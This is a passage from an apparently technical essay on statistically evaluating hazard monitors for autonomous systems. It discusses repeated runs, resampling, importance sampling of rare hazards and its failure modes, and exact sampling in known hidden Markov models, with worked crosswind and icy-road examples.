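Skurka and colleagues ran every method ten times and plotted the average with a band of one standard deviation. The band shows how much the results vary between runs, but it does not make up for a small number of hazards.

Suppose ten training runs each produce a monitor, and all ten monitors miss the same three of the same ten hazards. The average miss rate is 30%, and the standard deviation between runs is zero. But three misses in ten hazards are compatible with true miss rates from 7% to 65%, and a hundred more training runs tested on the same hazards would not narrow this range. If each run had its own test traces, the ten runs would cover 100 different hazards and give a better estimate of the average miss rate of monitors trained this way, although the monitor an operator installs could still be better or worse than average.

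A benchmark with more hazards still needs repeated runs. When Li and colleagues accidentally ran an older robot policy twice on the same 250 episodes, it succeeded in 85.6% of them the first time and 83.6% the second. Their confidence intervals, which come from resampling the episodes, do not include this variation.

Resampling single episodes also does not account for the similarity between episodes of the same task. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a different way of choosing the robot's actions raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 16.8. When they also resampled the ten tasks, the interval widened to between −1.6 and 22.0, which includes zero. Evaluators of monitors can likewise resample airports or types of vehicle.

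### Sampling hazards more often

Most runs in an ordinary simulation are safe, and the number of runs needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the base rate of hazards. Importance sampling makes hazards more common in the simulation and corrects for this with weights. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard form. If a run $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in operation and $q(x)$ in the modified simulation, its weight is $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$. The estimated miss rate is the total weight of the missed hazards divided by the total weight of all hazards.

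Suppose an approach is hazardous exactly when the maintenance vehicle crosses, which happens in 2% of approaches. If the evaluators raise the crossing rate to 50%, 500 runs contain about 250 hazards instead of ten. Each hazard has a weight of $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$. Because the weights are equal, the miss rate is the share of these hazards that the monitor misses, and a test without misses shows a rate below 1.2%.

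Unequal weights make the estimate less reliable. If 99 hazards have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, whether the monitor catches that one hazard changes the estimated miss rate by about 50 percentage points. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, warns that such extreme weights arise when the modified simulation underrepresents some of the more likely ways in which the event occurs. The estimate can then be poor even though the event occurs more often in the modified simulation.

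Worse, the neglected hazards may never appear in the simulated runs, and then evaluators see no large weight to alert them to the problem. Arief and colleagues prove this for a hazard with two causes. For example, suppose that crosswind has a standard normal distribution and that an approach is hazardous if the wind is at least 3 from the right or at least 2 from the left. The evaluators know only about the hazard from the right, so they shift the average wind to 3 in that direction. The true probability of a hazard is 2.4%, but 10,000 simulated runs would almost always give an estimate near 0.135%, with an apparent standard error of only about 2% of that value. If the monitor caught every hazard from the right and missed every one from the left, its estimated miss rate would be zero, although it would actually miss 94% of hazards.

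Automated hazard searches can fail in the same way. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a test problem with three separate failure regions, where adaptive methods easily miss the third and produce a biased estimate. The paper could check its results against 100 million ordinary samples, far too many to run on a detailed flight simulator.

One safeguard is to draw part of the sample from the ordinary simulation. If 1,000 of the 10,000 crosswind runs used the normal wind distribution, about 23 of them would be hazards from the left. With weights calculated for the combined distribution, no run could have a weight above 10. Arief and colleagues instead train a classifier to enclose all hazardous conditions, then estimate the probability of the enclosed region, which gives an upper bound on how often hazards occur. The region is guaranteed to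 contain every hazardous condition only if making a hazardous condition more extreme never makes it safe.

For long runs, the simulation has to change many decisions in sequence. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adjusts the sampling to the current state at each step. On four simulated systems, this method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than ordinary simulation and earlier importance-sampling methods.

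Finding hazards is easier than estimating how common they are. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two search methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary simulation had found none. Such failures help show what a monitor misses, but evaluators can't convert the share of them it misses into a miss rate in operation unless they know how likely each failure is. The same caution applies to the plain HMM's errors on unlikely-15.

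### Exact sampling when the model is known

The benchmarks in the 2026 comparison allow a simpler solution, because each is a known HMM. Let $v_t(s)$ be the probability that a run in state $s$ at step $t$ goes on to a violation. Evaluators can compute these values by working backwards from the last step, and then simulate with the transition probabilities

$$P'_t(s,s') = \frac{P(s,s')\,v_{t+1}(s')}{v_t(s)}.$$

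If the starting states are reweighted in the same way, every run ends in a violation, all weights are equal, and the kinds of hazard occur in the same proportions as in the original model.

When the car is on a dry road with two steps to go, it slides off within those two steps with probability 0.325. In the original model, it moves to ice with probability 0.9 and off the road with probability 0.1. In the modified simulation, these probabilities become $0.9 \times 0.25/0.325 \approx 0.69$ and $0.1/0.325 \approx 0.31$, and a car that reaches the ice always slides off on the next step.

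For the larger landing A model, the backward computation takes about nine million multiplications (160 steps times 56,577 transitions), and an ordinary computer can do these in seconds. Evaluators could then produce 299 hazards from 299 runs, however rare violations are, and measure false alarms separately on ordinary safe runs. This would give the test enough hazards, but it would not improve the training.

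The method cannot be used for a real runway because nobody knows the transition probabilities. Even with perfect sampling, a simulated test covers only the hazards the simulator can produce.
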